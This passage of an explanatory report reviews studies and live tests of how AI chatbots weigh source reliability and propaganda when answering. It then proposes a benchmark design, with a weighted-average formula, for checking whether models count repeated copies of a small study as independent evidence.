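Even so, asking for a rating first raised the correlation with reliability from 0.03 to 0.09. Telling models to combine the old answer with the new evidence in proportion to the source's reliability also helped, but they abandoned correct answers more often. Asking models to check their original answers first made them better at keeping correct ones. Step-by-step reasoning improved two measures of whether models moved toward the truth.

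Models tended to use outside figures better on question sets they already answered well (a correlation of 0.58). Web search may therefore help least with obscure claims, where a model's stored knowledge is weakest.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found the same gap between judging sources and acting on those judgments. They wrote documents in the styles of various websites about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, and labeled each with a matching web address. All the models they tested could say which sources were better. They then gave the models three tasks, each with a warning to disregard untrustworthy documents. The table shows how often three of the models made mistakes when the bad source was the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site or an unattributed rant.

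| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the bad source has the answer | 99–100% | 99–100% | 37–71% |
| Choose between a good source and a bad one | 10–28% | 1–28% | 3–16% |
| Write a summary without using the bad source | 20–46% | 41–56% | 5–25% |

When two sources disagreed, OpenAI's o3 had an error rate of 8% or less in eight of the nine pairings. But it repeated the bad source almost every time there was nothing to contradict it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes used information despite its own warnings about the source. In one case its output stated that fan fiction was not a factual source, then included in the summary a grant program that only the fan fiction mentioned.

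Models that reason before answering generally did better, but larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family. All of these models are at least a year old, and the test never included more than two relevant documents, so it can't show what happens when copies outnumber a better source. The test is more informative about searches that find only one page with an answer. If that page is a list of coffee facts, no other document disputes the claim, and the model has to doubt it based on the source alone. Models did worst on this task.

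### When the track record is in the prompt

Models can make more use of reliability when the text they read includes evidence of it. In one of three experiments in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six models read about two people in an invented village who forecast the river's level every week. According to a log, one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. One of the forecasters then endorsed an explanation for a local event, for example that a summer fever came from the goat pens or from spirits at the burial ground.

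Five of the models rated natural explanations 18 to 30 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the better forecaster endorsed them. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most six points. Ratings of spiritual explanations started near zero, which could have hidden an effect, so Guan also told the models that they lived in a village where spirits exist. The gap between the two kinds of explanation remained in four of the five models.

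How the forecasters explained their skill also mattered. When the better forecaster credited a river spirit instead of a measuring post, the advantage on natural explanations shrank by about 5 to 18 points in all six models, even though the log was the same.

Ashkinaze and colleagues' models had to recall an outlet's reputation, while Guan's were given a source's track record in the prompt. This may explain much of the difference between the results, and it suggests that a search tool could help by attaching a track record to each page. But the record would have to be relevant. Most of the models gave the better river forecaster considerable credit on what causes a fever, although skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowledge about fevers. A news site with an excellent record on elections might get the same undeserved credit for a story about a study of 40 students.

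In another experiment, Guan attributed meaningless New Age statements to either a physicist or a spiritual leader. People had found them more credible from the physicist, but models found them more credible from the spiritual leader in ten of twelve comparisons. After Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, models favored the physicist in ten of twelve. The experiment used only two statements of each kind, but the result is a good reason to keep the wording the same when comparing sources. Otherwise, a coffee claim full of brain terminology might seem more credible with a scientist's name attached simply because the wording matches the source.

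In the third experiment, the models answered as individual survey participants who held a scientific belief without knowing the mechanism behind it. When a trusted expert said the mechanism was unknown, the models' confidence fell by 0.6 to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.0 for the participants themselves. Models do respond to at least one kind of caveat when it is in the text, although an unknown mechanism is very different from a small sample.

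### Tests of live chatbots

The experiments so far supplied the documents or the claim. Live chatbots choose what to search for, and two tests from August 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how well the chatbots do.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) had the more favorable result. With NewsGuard's help, NPR took 15 false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

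*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots left the false story unchallenged in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines did so on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them, although Google's summaries were mostly right.

Those percentages overstate how exact the comparison with search engines is. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with nine false links and one correction would pass. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the total for Russian stories. The 300 answers and results pages covered only 15 stories, so they are far from independent.

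Around 30 of the chatbots' answers fell between a full debunking and a complete failure. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. A tester who checks whether an answer contains a caveat should therefore also record where the caveat appears.

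Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran a trial in which its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims just before publishing fact checks of them. It reported 39 major errors in the first five months. Most involved fake or mislabeled images and videos, such as an AI-generated picture of a broken airplane window that ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model called real.

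Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it collected, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate or compared with NPR's percentages. It also reached the models through developer interfaces and gave them links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google objected that some of the Gemini models were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact checks were already online, so the result doesn't show what Gemini would have answered on the first day.

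Timing probably explains part of the disagreement. NPR collected its answers in mid-July, when some of the stories had been circulating for months, while Full Fact asked about claims it had not yet debunked. When Full Fact asked again after publication, several models gave corrected answers, often citing the fact check. Five errors persisted, and Grok replaced one false statement with another.

Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others supports the same conclusion. Abu-Fadel reports that the models they tested rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the others. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to refute, so the fact-checks may not explain the whole difference. Still, the coffee claim is closer to the second group because nobody has published a rebuttal that a search could find. Retrieved text did not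 reliably correct psychology myths, even though those have been debunked many times.

Another Full Fact project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, comes closer to testing for lost caveats. Researchers asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None of the models repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions, but several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. This is the same kind of error as applying a result from 40 students to all coffee drinkers, and a test for false claims alone would have missed it.

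### Building a test with small studies

None of these tests used findings from small studies. The models chose between invented details, revised numerical estimates, or answered questions about politics and the news. They never had to weigh a study of 40 people against one of 350. A test for science factoids would give the model a small study whose finding is repeated on many pages and a large study whose finding appears on only one.

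Suppose that the 40 students who took part in the coffee experiment recalled 2.8 more words with regular coffee, and that a trial with 350 people found a benefit of only 0.2 words. If the model reads both and estimates the benefit, its answer shows how heavily it weighted the small study:

estimate = (40 × *k* × 2.8 + 350 × 0.2) / (40 × *k* + 350)

This is an average weighted by the number of participants, and *k* is how many times the model has in effect counted the small study. Counting it once gives about 0.5 words, and counting ten copies as ten studies gives 1.6. An estimate of 1.0 words would mean the model had in effect counted it about four times. Even 0.5 is probably too high, because small studies with significant results tend to overestimate effects, so any estimate from 0.2 to 0.5 would be sensible.

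The large trial would stay the same in every version of the test, while the other pages changed.

| Pages that accompany the large trial | Sensible answer |
|---|---|
| The small study, once | 0.2 to 0.5 words |
| One blog post about the small study, ten times word for word | 0.2 to 0.5 words |
| Ten reworded posts that all name the small study | 0.2 to 0.5 words |
| Ten reworded posts that give the result but no study or sample size | A cautious answer noting that the posts may share a source |
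| Ten separate studies of 40 students, with an average benefit of 2.8 words | About 1.6 words |

The last row tests whether the model has learned to ignore agreement. An answer of 0.5 there means the model is discounting data from 400 participants, while an answer of 1.6 in every row means it isn't distinguishing copies from new evidence.

To measure the effect of the source, the tester would run each version with the large trial on a medical journal's site, a newspaper's site and a personal blog. If the model's estimate depends more on the site than on the number of copies, reliability outweighs repetition. The tester should also vary the order of the pages. Half the tests should reverse the results, so that the small study finds almost nothing and the large one finds a clear benefit. Otherwise, a model that always expects a small benefit would appear to be weighing the sources carefully.

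The test should use invented treatments, because a model already has some stored knowledge about real ones such as coffee. Using about 100 of them would keep one odd example from determining the result. A second round could use real findings from small studies that researchers have since repeated with large samples. The model would answer first with search switched off and then with the documents supplied.

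The tester should also record whether the answer mentions both sample sizes and the disagreement between the studies. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to score the second point. Its program splits an answer into claims and labels whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. The score is the share of contradicting documents among those labeled as supporting or contradicting, and a lower score is better.

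The tester would need to correct that score for copies. Suppose an answer states that coffee improves memory, and ten copied posts support it while the large trial contradicts it. The score is 1/11, or 0.09, which looks like a minor disagreement. Counting the ten posts as one source raises it to 1/2. To do this, the tester would first have to group documents by origin, using shared mistakes and odd phrases to identify retelling chains.

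In a live version of the test, researchers also need to record which pages the search returned and how much of each the model read. A large trial that only one page cites may not appear in the results, and a short excerpt from the trial may leave out that it had 350 participants. In either case, a model could weigh its sources perfectly and still repeat the result from 40 students.
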